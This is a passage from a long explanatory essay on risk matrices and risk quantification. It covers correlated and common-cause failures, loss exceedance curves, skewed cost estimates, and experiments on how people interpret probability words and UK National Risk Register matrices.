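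Getting one of these steps slightly wrong can cause a large error. Suppose a river has two sizes of flood:

| Flood | Chance per year | Chance that the levee fails | Loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 1% | £20 million |
| Extreme | 1% | 50% | £200 million |

The expected loss is £1.02 million a year, made up of £20,000 from ordinary floods and £1 million from extreme ones. Suppose one team estimates the chance of a flood at 11%, assuming that ordinary and extreme floods never occur in the same year. A second team correctly estimates that the levee fails in about 5.5% of floods. A third team averages the loss over all floods, most of which are ordinary, and reports £36.4 million. Multiplying the three estimates gives about £218,000, less than a quarter of the true figure. The third team should have averaged the loss over only the floods in which the levee fails, most of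 which are extreme. That average is £170 million, and using it gives the correct total of £1.02 million.

Separately scored factors often fail this test. If an assessor rates vulnerability by imagining a typical attack, that attack may differ from the one behind the threat rating. If she rates consequence by the worst case, the rating doesn't describe the average successful attack. Mismatches are more likely when separate groups of experts supply the ratings, and the National Research Council reports that DHS assessed threats, vulnerabilities and consequences to critical infrastructure in three component analyses. It also reports that FEMA cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some grant programmes, to make the results depend less on assumptions about threat. A chain of conditional probabilities has no weights to adjust, so the FEMA scores were not expected losses of the kind Ezell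 and colleagues defined.

Conditional factors also need to be updated together. Among the deeper uncertainties of flood analysis, the National Research Council lists the tendency of better protection to encourage building on the flood plain. If a higher levee halves the chance of a flood and developers then double the value of the property behind it, the expected loss stays the same, but an assessor who revises only the likelihood would record a fall. Krisper notes more generally that changes in correlated factors can cancel out, and that correcting for them requires ratio scales. Ratings from 1 to 5 are not ratio scales, so defining the factors conditionally does not make their product valid.

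### The dispute between Brown and Cox and Ezell

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the words "given that it occurs" hide why the attack occurs. Most of their article concerns attackers who respond to the assessment or do their own research, but one of their examples requires neither. In that example, the chance of success varies from day to day, and the attacker strikes only on a day when it reaches a threshold.

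Suppose the chance that an attack would succeed varies from day to day and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 0.5 will succeed in 75% of attacks, and one who waits for at least 0.9 will succeed in 95%. An assessor who averages over all days will put vulnerability at 50%, which is too low for both. The formula is still exact if she uses the probability of success given an attack, but she cannot know that probability without knowing the attacker's threshold. This is a strong objection to the claim that experts can supply the factors.

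Ezell then complained that "simple toy examples" did not prove that Brown and Cox's methods would scale up to real terrorism analysis. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that a small example is enough to disprove a general claim, in this case that the product is a useful way to set defensive priorities. They said that the correlations the product omits can reverse its rankings.

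Their logic is sound, but it applies only to the product of separately assessed factors. Ezell and colleagues' version omits no correlations if assessors follow its definitions. A counterexample also cannot show how often rankings reverse in practice. To find out, someone would have to compare separately scored factors with properly conditional estimates for the same targets.

### Risks with a common cause

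A risk register usually treats each entry as a separate event. Hopkinson (2021), in *The Threat-Opportunity Risk Matrix Paradox*, lists eight assumptions behind common ways of ranking project risks and says professional guidance typically fails to acknowledge these assumptions. One is that the outcome of each risk is independent of the others.

In his example, a project faces three threats with probabilities of 70%, 50% and 30%, and each would add $100,000 to the cost. The sponsor adds $300,000 to the budget to cover them all. If the threats are independent, the chance that the project will need the whole reserve is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. If one underlying problem, such as an unreliable supplier, causes all three, the chance could be as high as 30%, even though the three entries in the register would be the same.

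With more risks, the difference can be very large. Suppose a company runs ten identical computer systems, each with a 10% chance of failing in a year and a loss of £1 million if it does. The systems may fail independently, or a single fault in their shared software may make them all fail at once. In the middle column below, the shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring, and each system also has about a 9.1% chance of failing for its own reasons, which keeps its total chance of failure at 10%.

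| Result for the year | No shared fault | Shared fault with a 1% chance | Shared fault causes every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| Chance of any loss | 65% | 62% | 10% |
| Chance of losing £5 million or more | 0.16% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Chance of losing all £10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 10% |

If each system is rated 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity, it scores 6, and the ten scores total 60 in every column. The company therefore cannot tell from the total whether losing all ten systems in one year is almost impossible or has a 10% chance. In the middle column, a shared cause accounts for only about a tenth of each system's failures but makes the loss of all ten 100 million times as likely as in the first column.

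Expected losses, unlike scores, add up correctly whether or not the risks are independent, as the first row shows. The company can use their sum to budget for an average year, but not to decide whether it could survive a bad one. Adding also fails when the harm depends on several failures happening together, as with backup systems. Eight to Late recounts Hubbard's example of United Flight 232, which crashed in 1989 after losing three hydraulic systems that were supposed to back each other up. All three were at the rear of the plane, where debris from a damaged turbine cut their lines.

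If three such systems each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 1 in a billion. A shared cause that had only a 1 in a million chance of disabling all three would make that loss about 1,000 times as likely. An engineer who rated the failures one by one might give each a modest severity, because the other two systems would still be working.

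Some people would rather face many small accidents than one disaster with the same expected number of deaths, a preference called catastrophe aversion. In 1980 Ralph Keeney showed that it conflicts with spreading risk fairly among people, but he assumed that the risks were independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends his result to dependent risks and derives conditions under which more correlation between two risks makes a situation more catastrophic. A catastrophe-averse person would find the third column of the table worse than the first, although the expected losses are equal.

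A common cause also affects which protective measure is worth buying. In the middle column, suppose the company can afford either to remove the shared fault or to prevent all other failures of one system. Removing the shared fault lowers each system's chance of failure from 10% to about 9.1%, which saves about £91,000 a year across the ten. Protecting one system lowers its chance of failure from 10% to 1%, which saves £90,000 a year. The two measures reduce expected loss by almost the same amount, but removing the shared fault cuts the chance of losing all ten systems from 1% to about 1 in 26 billion, while protecting one system leaves that chance at 1%.

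## Replacing a range of outcomes with one product

The ten computer systems had an expected loss of £1 million a year with or without a shared fault, but the fault raised the chance of losing all ten from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10. Every probability and loss in that example was exact. Very different patterns of loss can also have the same average for a single risk. This is true even if the risk's factors are independent and lie on ratio scales, so that their product is the correct expected loss.

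### Scenarios and the loss exceedance curve

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition that keeps the whole pattern. An analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, then writes each answer as a triplet (s, p, x) of scenario, probability and damage. The risk is the complete set of triplets. For the wet floor at the hospital entrance, the set might look like this:

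| Worst fall in the year | Probability | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 30% | £500 | 40.1% |
| Broken wrist | 8% | £10,000 | 10.1% |
| Broken hip | 2% | £50,000 | 2.1% |
| Death | 0.1% | £2 million | 0.1% |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. A loss of at least £50,000 requires a broken hip or a death, so its probability is 2% plus 0.1%. Plotting this column against the losses gives a descending staircase called the loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability of exceeding any given loss. The chance of losing more than £20,000, for example, is 2.1%. Kaplan and Garrick treat the staircase as an approximation to a smooth curve, because "broken wrist" covers many fractures with different costs.

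Their best-known examples come from the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which plotted the frequency of deaths from causes such as air crashes and dam failures. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Risk Curve* calls such a graph an FN curve when the horizontal axis shows the number of deaths. The National Academies' *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996) describes the same steps for releases of radioactive material from a waste store.

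No list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a row for everything the analyst has not thought of and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing of the kind has happened so far. That evidence can put an upper limit on the estimated frequency of such events, but it gives little idea of how bad they would be.

The wet floor's expected loss is £150 + £800 + £1,000 + £2,000, or £3,950 a year. The total does not show that about half of it comes from a death with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

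A hazard with a 50% chance each year of killing 20 people and one with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million have the same product, 10 deaths a year. Over a century, the first has a 96% chance of killing between 800 and 1,200 people, while the second has a 99.9% chance of killing nobody. Their exceedance curves cross because the first is more likely to kill at least 10 people in a year, but only the second can kill more than 20. Kaplan and Garrick therefore object to defining risk as probability "times" consequence and prefer probability "and" consequence. They say that neither risk is simply the larger when two curves cross.

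### Which severity to rate

An assessor who uses a matrix has to reduce the list of scenarios to one severity and one likelihood. Suppose she calls a 30% or 40% chance "Likely", 8% "Possible", 2% "Unlikely" and 0.1% "Rare". On NPSA's hospital matrix, the wet floor can then get any of these scores:

| Severity she rates | Likelihood she rates | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely harm, a bruise (1) | A bruise (4) | 4 | Moderate |
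| Broken wrist (3) | A broken wrist (3) | 9 | High |
| Broken hip with a month in hospital (4) | A broken hip (2) | 8 | High |
| Worst case, a death (5) | A death (1) | 5 | Moderate |
| Average harm, about £9,850 (3) | Any harmful fall (4) | 12 | High |
| Worst case, a death (5) | Any harmful fall (4) | 20 | Extreme |

The hazard is the same in every row. The last row mistakenly combines the severity of the worst fall with the likelihood of any fall, which is easy to do if a form asks only for "likelihood" and "severity". Yellman (2000), in *The Three Facets of Risk*, warned that people often take severity to mean the greatest possible loss, and that this can make their conclusions much too optimistic or much too pessimistic. The correct expected loss is the average harm multiplied by the chance of any harm. Multiplying £2 million by the 40.1% chance of any harmful fall instead gives £802,000,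 about 200 times the true figure, and multiplying it by the 0.1% chance of a death gives £2,000, about half the true figure.

Some organisations have a rule for choosing which outcome to rate. For the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), departments assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of each risk after discounting highly unlikely variations. They rate the likelihood of that scenario occurring at least once in the assessment period. A document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows that officials agreed the scenario before asking departments to fill in its likelihood and impacts. Whoever chooses the scenario therefore largely determines where the risk falls on the matrix.

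The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5% to 25%, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. A milder pandemic would presumably be more likely and do less damage, so it would belong in a different cell of the register's matrix. Electricity failure appears on the matrix twice, with a catastrophic impact for the collapse of the national transmission system and a moderate impact for the failure of a regional network. On the register's economic scale, catastrophic means tens of billions of pounds and moderate means hundreds of millions.

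The reasonable worst case suits emergency planning because a planner needs to know how many generators or hospital beds to have ready. It is less suitable for comparing risks. Two hazards may have the same 3% chance of a catastrophe, but one may also cause moderate damage every other year. A matrix that plots only the catastrophe puts them in the same place. Since the Covid-19 pandemic, the government has begun to use more than one scenario for some risks, which partly addresses this problem.

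The 2025 register also groups some sensitive risks and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. This averaging can hide the largest losses too. For example, on the economic scale, a £5 million loss scores 1 and a £50 billion loss scores 5. Their average score is 3, which represents hundreds of millions of pounds, but their average loss is about £25 billion, which scores 5.

### Multiplying typical values

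Assessors often rate each factor by its typical value, which can be far below its average. Suppose the cost of a power cut is the number of homes affected, times the hours without power, times the cost per home per hour. An assessor's median estimates are 10,000 homes, 5 hours and £2, meaning she thinks each true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. The product of the medians is £100,000. She also thinks each value has a 5% chance of being more than ten times its median, so the 95th percentiles are 100,000 homes, 50 hours and £20.

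Assume that the three factors are independent and lognormal, which means that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median. A factor of ten is a distance of ln 10 on the logarithmic scale, so the standard deviation of each logarithm is

σ = ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.40.

The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), so for each factor

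mean / median = e^(1.40²/2) = e^0.98 = 2.66.

The mean is higher than the median because high values are farther from the median than equally likely low values. If the median is 10, for example, a value of 100 is 90 above it, while an equally likely value of 1 is only 9 below it.

When factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. The expected cost is therefore £1.9 million, which is 2.66³, or about 19, times the £100,000 given by the product of the medians.

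Finding the 95th percentile of the cost takes one more step. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the standard deviation grows from σ to √3 × σ. The 95th percentile is then

e^(1.645 × √3 × σ) = e^(√3 × ln 10) = 10^√3 ≈ 54

times the median, or £5.4 million. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles would go too far the other way. It gives £100 million, a cost that the power cut has only about a 0.2% chance of exceeding.

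The size of the error depends heavily on how uncertain the factors are:

| 95th percentile of each factor, as a multiple of its median | Expected product, as a multiple of the product of medians | 95th percentile of the product, as a multiple of its median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 10 | 19 | 54 |

Multiplying medians tends to push the risks that people understand least down the list, because it understates a risk more when the risk is more uncertain. For example, a repair that will certainly cost £1 million would rank above the power cut by medians but below it by expected cost. If every risk were equally uncertain, the method would understate all of them by the same factor and leave their order unchanged, but real lists mix familiar risks with obscure ones. The lognormal shape is an assumption, and it cannot be exactly right for a probability,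 which never exceeds 1. But any factor with a long upper tail will usually have a mean well above its median.

An assessor can avoid the 19-fold error by multiplying means. She would then report £1.9 million, which is correct as an average but a poor description of the power cut. The cost has only an 11% chance of exceeding that figure, and a 5% chance of exceeding £5.4 million.

### Uncertainty about the probability itself

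Even a loss exceedance curve can leave out how unsure the analyst is about the frequency of losses, which matters to a decision. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a frequency, which one could in principle measure over many repeated trials, from a probability, which expresses how confident someone is. They recommend showing uncertainty about the frequency by drawing a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. An analyst could then say, for instance, that she is 90% confident that losses above £50,000 occur in no more than 4% of years.

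Suppose a factory can install either of two valves, and a failure would cost £10 million. Thousands of years of combined service show that the old model fails in 1% of years. The new model has a 10% chance of containing a design flaw that would make it fail in 10% of years, and without the flaw it never fails. Each model has a 1% chance of failing next year, so each has an expected loss of £100,000 for that year. But if the factory replaces each failed valve with another of the same design, the chance of three or more failures over 20 years is 0.1% for the old model and 3.2% for the new one.

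The two valves also differ in how much an inspection is worth. Suppose a backup system would prevent next year's loss for £60,000. Without further information, the backup is worth buying for either valve. If an inspection could show whether the new valve has the design flaw, nine times out of ten the factory would learn that it needs no backup, so its average spending on backup would fall from £60,000 to £6,000. The inspection is therefore worth up to £54,000. A similar inspection of the old valve would be worth nothing, because its failure frequency is already known. A manager who sees only the product, £100,000 for each valve, has no reason to treat them differently.

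Rating the frequency on a short scale makes this harder to see. Krisper points out that an assessor cannot record an estimate that spans several categories, and that a precise estimate becomes as vague as the category it falls in. The National Risk Register gives confidence ratings and draws lines on each risk's own page to show the uncertainty, but its summary matrix gives each risk a single position. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, a *Safety Science* review of ways to show this uncertainty, found that the question had received relatively little attention.

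### The Naval Postgraduate School comparison

In a critique written at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Wall applied a risk matrix and decision theory to the same problem. In his example, an official wants to know whether doing nothing about earthquake damage for 20 years carries a significant risk. In the quantitative approach, geologists supply the average number and size of earthquakes, engineers supply the damage each size would cause, and a spreadsheet simulates the total cost many times to produce a full distribution of costs.

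The official then applies her payoff function to each cost. In Wall's example, she treats a cost of 20 units as the dividing line between gain and loss. A cost of y is worth (20 − y)^0.8 if y is below 20, and −5 × (y − 20)^0.7 if y is above 20. A cost of 10 counts as a gain of 6.3, and a cost of 30 counts as a loss of 25. The average payoff over the simulated costs is −8.4, so she concludes that the risk is significant. If her dividing line were above about 27.8, the average would be positive and she would conclude that the risk is not significant.

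Wall gives the experts the same full distribution and asks them to place the earthquake risk in a matrix. Under one set of category limits, a "marginal" cost has a 33% chance, which counts as "unlikely", and a "serious" cost has a 66% chance, which counts as "likely". With the usual numbering, the experts could score the risk 2 × 2 = 4 or 3 × 3 = 9, and the method has no rule for choosing between them. Moving the official's line between gain and loss changed the answer in the quantitative approach, but it changes neither of these scores.

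The comparison shows that perfect knowledge of a risk does not determine its place on a matrix. People usually use a matrix when they lack a simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse a matrix performs in practice. Wall replies that building a model would take the experts no longer than filling in a matrix, but he offers no evidence for this.

His choice of payoff function also weakens one of his arguments. He objects that multiplying scores assumes decision-makers are risk neutral, caring only about the average, when in fact they are risk averse. But his function is risk seeking for losses, because raising a loss to the power 0.7 makes each extra unit matter less than the one before. If the losses are deaths and the dividing line is zero, the function makes the 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths about 26 times less bad than the 50% chance of 20 deaths. Many people would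 want the opposite ranking. Squaring the number of deaths, for example, would make the million-death hazard 50,000 times as bad as the other.

This disagreement is a good reason to keep the exceedance curve separate from anyone's preferences. Wall wants to add a fourth item to each of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, how the decision-maker feels about the outcome. He acknowledges that Kaplan and Garrick left it out because they wanted to inform the public, who would settle their preferences through politics. People with different attitudes to disaster can all use the same curve, whereas a single number has one attitude built in.

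### Why scores do not add up

Managers often want a total for a department or a whole company. In 1999, researchers in financial mathematics proposed conditions that any sensible measure of risk should satisfy, and called measures that satisfy them coherent. Krisper applies these conditions to risk matrices. Two of them matter for totals. If ρ(X) is the measured risk of an uncertain loss X, then

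ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any positive λ, and ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The first condition is that doubling every possible loss doubles the measured risk. Risk scores don't meet it, since a legal claim that grows from £2,000 to £4,000 keeps the same NPSA rating. The second condition is that the measured risk of two risks combined is never more than the sum of their separate measurements, because a bad result on one may coincide with a good result on the other.

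Scores can satisfy the second condition and still give useless totals, because the total depends partly on how finely someone has divided the register. Accident splitting put each fire at the four-building site in a lower likelihood category, but it can raise the total. One entry rated 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity scores 9, while four entries rated 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity score 24 together.

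Replacing scores with a bad-case loss in pounds does not necessarily help. Suppose each of two independent sites has a 4% chance of losing £1 million. The 95th percentile of the loss is zero at each site, because the chance of a loss is below 5%, so a company that added the two figures would set aside nothing. But the chance that at least one site suffers a loss is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the 95th percentile of the combined loss is £1 million.

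Expected loss avoids both problems. It doubles when the losses double, and it adds up exactly, as it did for the ten computer systems. Krisper says that impact times probability satisfies all the conditions for coherence when the factors have ratio scales. That is a good reason to add up expected losses, but one number still isn't enough to describe a risk, since the two hazards with 10 expected deaths a year get equal values.

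### When expected loss is enough

Relying on expected loss is most defensible when an organisation faces many small, independent risks. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a £10,000 claim, expects to pay £1 million a year and has about a 95% chance of paying between £0.8 million and £1.2 million. The distribution of losses on any one policy hardly matters, so the insurer would gain little from drawing an exceedance curve for each.

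A government that counts every death equally could defend treating the two hazards as equal. Kaplan and Garrick are right that the hazards are different, but that difference alone doesn't make preventing one worth more than preventing the other. If a million deaths in one year would also overwhelm hospitals and bring down public services, the analyst can add that harm to the consequence and recalculate the expected loss.

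This reasoning fails when one loss is large compared with what the organisation can afford. A 1% yearly chance of losing £100 million has the same expected loss as the insurer's 10,000 policies. But a firm with £20 million in reserves has about a 40% chance of going bankrupt from it within 50 years, and once bankrupt it can't make up the loss in better years. Many small losses can also bankrupt a firm if a common cause makes them happen together.

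Even if losses are independent and individually small, their average may be far from the expected cost when they are very skewed. The standard deviation of the power cut's cost is about 19 times the mean, so a company would need about 36,000 independent power cuts of that kind for the standard deviation of their average cost to fall to 10% of the expected cost. With only a few dozen, the average would probably be much lower than the expected cost, and the company might take that as evidence that its estimate was too high.

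## How people fill in and read risk matrices

Most of the errors described so far would occur even if every assessor chose the right category and every reader understood it. More errors can arise when an assessor turns a belief about a risk into a category, and when a manager later interprets that category. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly with volunteers and hypothetical risks.

### What "unlikely" means to different readers

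Much of the evidence on probability words comes from climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines these words numerically, so that "unlikely" means a chance below 33%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from an IPCC report, four of them slightly altered. The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey, then gave the lowest and highest values they thought it could mean.

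One group saw only the sentences, and another could click a button at any time to open the IPCC's table of meanings. The other two groups saw a numerical range printed beside every term. In the table below, a person's range fits the guide if both its ends lie within the official meaning.

| Term | Official meaning | Ranges that fit, no guide | Ranges that fit, guide available | Median estimate, words alone | Median estimate, words with numbers |
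|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% | 33% | 17% |

Letting people look up the terms in a guide helped only a little. About three-quarters of those who could look up "unlikely" still thought it might mean more than 33%, and half of those who could look up "very unlikely" gave a range entirely above 10%. Without numbers in the text, the median estimate was the same for both terms. Printing the numbers beside the words worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official meaning from 53% to 41%.

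Some of the confusion may come from how the sentences were worded, since three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", as in "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the data and found that negative wording made people's judgements worse. But that cannot explain the poor results for "likely" and "very likely".

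The pattern holds beyond Illinois. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a follow-up with almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and numbers beside the words brought their readings closer to the official meanings. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the terms used by US intelligence agencies on 924 people. Agreement with the official meanings was 66% when the numbers stood in brackets after the words, and 32% when readers had no guide. Showing the numbers only on request made little difference.

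Another remedy is to define the terms as people already use them. Budescu and colleagues derived new category limits from American respondents' everyday usage and tested them on the British and Australian answers. The share of answers that fitted rose from 26% with the IPCC's limits to about 40% with the new ones, but most still did not fit.

Official bodies also disagree on definitions. According to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% for the IPCC and 60% to 90% for NATO. Someone who moves between organisations may therefore use the same word differently at each.

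These experiments tested how people read the words, whereas an assessor starts with a belief and chooses a word for it. But if people disagree about what a word means, they will also disagree about when to use it. Suppose two hospital assessors both think a fatal accident has a 20% chance of happening. One uses "Unlikely" for anything below a third and rates the likelihood 2, while the other keeps it for chances below 10% and chooses "Possible", which rates 3. On the NPSA matrix, the accident scores 10 (High) for the first assessor and 15 (Extreme) for the second. Two people may also both write "Unlikely" when one has 2% in mind and the other 30%, which Budescu and colleagues call "an illusion of communication". This is harder to notice because neither person has any reason to ask what the other meant.

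In earlier research, people interpreted the same probability word differently depending on the severity of the event. If assessors do the same, the likelihood rating already reflects some of the severity, and multiplying it by the severity rating partly counts severity twice.

### Crowding and disagreement among raters

People also tend to use only part of a scale. According to eight2late, Hubbard found that 75% of people's ratings on five-point scales were 3s or 4s. If likelihood and severity ratings both follow this pattern, 3s and 4s are equally common, and the two ratings are independent, then 56% of risks fall into four of the 25 cells and 28% score 12.

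Small changes of opinion matter more when ratings are crowded together. A risk rated 3 and 3 scores 9, and 57% of the other risks score higher. If the assessor raises one rating to 4, the score becomes 12 and only 27% score higher. With evenly spread ratings, the same change would reduce the share from 40% to 24%. Crowding also makes range compression worse, though it is not necessarily a mistake, since people seldom list trivial risks and true catastrophes are few.

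Disagreement between raters matters most when the raters are professionals judging risks in their own field. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers asked ten accident investigators at a large European airline to judge the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real events. The investigators' agreement was low to moderate. A second study at the same airline used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots, and only four proved reliable enough to count as experts. Both samples are small, but the participants had far more relevant experience than the typical user of a matrix.

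Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities. Assessors sometimes gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after long reflection. Ball and Watt attributed the disagreement to differences in values and beliefs about the world, which better category definitions would not remove. They concluded that the matrix may be of little or no benefit in this setting, although they are sometimes listed among its moderate defenders.

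The guidance for the British health service's matrix required it to give consistent results when used by staff in different roles. However, the international standard on risk assessment, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists "significant variation between raters" among the method's limitations. Even modest variation can change a decision. If one hospital assessor rates a risk 2 for both factors and another rates it 4 for both, each is only one level from the middle of the scale, but the scores are 4 and 16, which the health service's matrix grades as Moderate and Extreme.

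### Experiments based on the UK National Risk Register

Risk registers often reach people who had no part in the ratings. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested how well members of the public understand a matrix modelled on the one in the UK National Risk Register. The test matrix has five likelihood categories, from "less than 0.2%" to "greater than 25%", and each covers probabilities about five times as high as the one before. Earlier research suggested that people might misread a roughly logarithmic scale like this. In a survey of professional ecologists, 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic.

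The first experiment randomly assigned 1,426 people to one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. All described one or two hypothetical flood risks. Participants did well on eight basic questions, such as which of two risks was more likely. They did much worse on 18 harder questions that depended on the uneven steps between categories, such as which of two risks had the larger reduction in likelihood.

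An example shows why people get the harder questions wrong. Suppose a flood barrier lowers risk A's likelihood from level 5 to level 4, and a drain lowers risk B's from level 2 to level 1. Both reductions are one level, but if each level is five times as likely as the one below, levels 1 to 5 have relative likelihoods of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The barrier then lowers relative likelihood by 500 and the drain lowers it by 4, so the barrier's reduction is 125 times as large.

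On the harder questions, the average scores were 7.6 out of 18 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for square cells, 7.75 for growing cells and 7.2 for plain text. Only the scores for growing cells were significantly higher than those for plain text, and the difference was about half a question.

The second experiment changed the labels. Sutherland and colleagues gave 1,273 new participants either the usual labels, 1 to 5, or the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and told all of them that each level was five times the one below. They also varied whether the explanation of each level stood in a separate key or along the axes (or, for the text format, within the sentences). These are the average scores out of 18:

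| Labels | Explanation of levels | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

The new labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4. They helped partly because some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer directly from the new labels. But most of the advantage remained when the researchers left those questions out. Scores on the basic questions fell slightly with the new labels, perhaps because 1 to 5 is more familiar.

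The grid itself contributed much less. People given a paragraph of text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.9, well above those given any matrix labelled 1 to 5 and close to those given the best matrix. Even with the best design, people got about seven of 18 answers wrong.

The new labels also make multiplication valid if both factors rise fivefold at each step. The hospital's oxygen failure (5, 1) and its wet floor (3, 3) would then both score 625. The register's likelihood categories have numerical limits, but Sutherland and colleagues describe its impact scale as ordinal. Using labels that suggest fivefold steps in impact would require evidence that the steps are that large.

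The Winton Centre, the Cambridge institute that ran the experiments, reports in *Which risk should I fix?* that the UK's 2020 National Risk Register used a matrix of the new shape. There was less evidence for the shape than for the labels, since growing cells did not significantly outperform ordinary ones in either experiment.

These results may not fully apply to professionals. Only 359 of the participants analysed in the second experiment had used risk matrices before, and in the first experiment the format made no clear difference for people with that experience. A real risk register also shows dozens of risks at once, which could make a grid more useful than a paragraph.

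### Colour

Colour can influence choices even when it adds no information. In randomised studies published in 2023, Proto and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reducing a risk or to state how much they would pay for a reduction. According to the Winton Centre's summary, people favoured measures that moved a risk from one colour of cell to another. The most numerate participants were the most likely to do this. The researchers recommend leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform people rather than persuade them.

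The manager who bought protection against theft instead of flood made the same mistake. According to Jensen and colleagues, the preferred practice in workplace safety is to treat red and green as aids to a decision, but organisations often state them as clear-cut rules. Such a rule would reinforce the bias, because a manager gets credit only for moving a risk across a colour border.

The University of Leeds' *Using categories to communicate risk information* says that people often find yellow weather warnings ambiguous and may not know how to respond. On the Met Office's matrix, yellow can mean either a likely event with minor impact or an unlikely event with severe impact, so people cannot tell from the colour alone what to do. For an unlikely but severe event, the Leeds researchers recommend adding a specific instruction, such as to keep checking for updates. They cite a 2024 study by Taylor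 and colleagues of how information on likelihood and impact affects the public's response to warnings.

Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, found evidence that people read darker areas of a hazard map as more dangerous. An earlier study found that people underestimated wildfire risk when the map used transparency to show the level of risk. Neither study used a matrix, but people may make a similar error when a matrix has pale yellow cells and dark green ones.

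### Whether matrices improve decisions

None of these studies shows that an organisation makes better decisions with a matrix than without one. The National Risk Register experiments come closest, because they compared matrices with text and some of their questions asked which risk to reduce. In the first experiment, the standard matrix had no significant advantage over a paragraph of text. In the second, both kinds of matrix did better than text on all the questions combined, but only by about one question in 24. Participants used ratings that someone else had supplied, and the experiments didn't test whether those ratings were any good.

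Reviews of practice give little support either. Kaya and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the formal risk assessment practice in hospitals*, analysed the risk policies of 100 English hospitals and found that they defined basic terms differently. The researchers concluded from these documents that relying on matrices and scores makes hospitals more likely to rank risks in the wrong order, but they did not compare the scores with later harm. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* covers only the words used for probability, and its reviewers found that the literature unanimously criticised using such words without numbers.

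Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a method works. In a comment on eight2late, Hubbard wrote that even a completely ineffectual method can have a strong placebo effect, convincing its users that it helps. He and Evans argued in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010) that the benefits people see in scoring are probably illusory in most cases. A fair test would have some teams use a matrix, others discuss the same risks without one, and a third set make numerical estimates, then compare how much harm each team's choices prevented. This would be slow and expensive because serious losses are rare, but researchers could run a cheaper version using past cases with known outcomes.

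### The practical defence

Many users would say they have a matrix mainly for reasons other than better rankings. Talbot (2017) makes the fullest case for this view in *What's right with risk matrices?*, arguing that a matrix promotes discussion, keeps a workshop on track, brings some consistency to priorities, directs attention to the largest risks and presents a lot of information compactly. He accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks most apply only to people who use a matrix in isolation.

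His conditions are demanding. Each risk needs a precise statement that names the consequence, asset, source and event. "Compromise of sensitive information" is too vague to rate, because it covers anything from foreign espionage to a briefcase stolen from a car. The likelihood and consequence levels need explicit definitions. When deciding how to spend money, a manager should compare the costs and benefits of the possible measures instead of relying on the rating.

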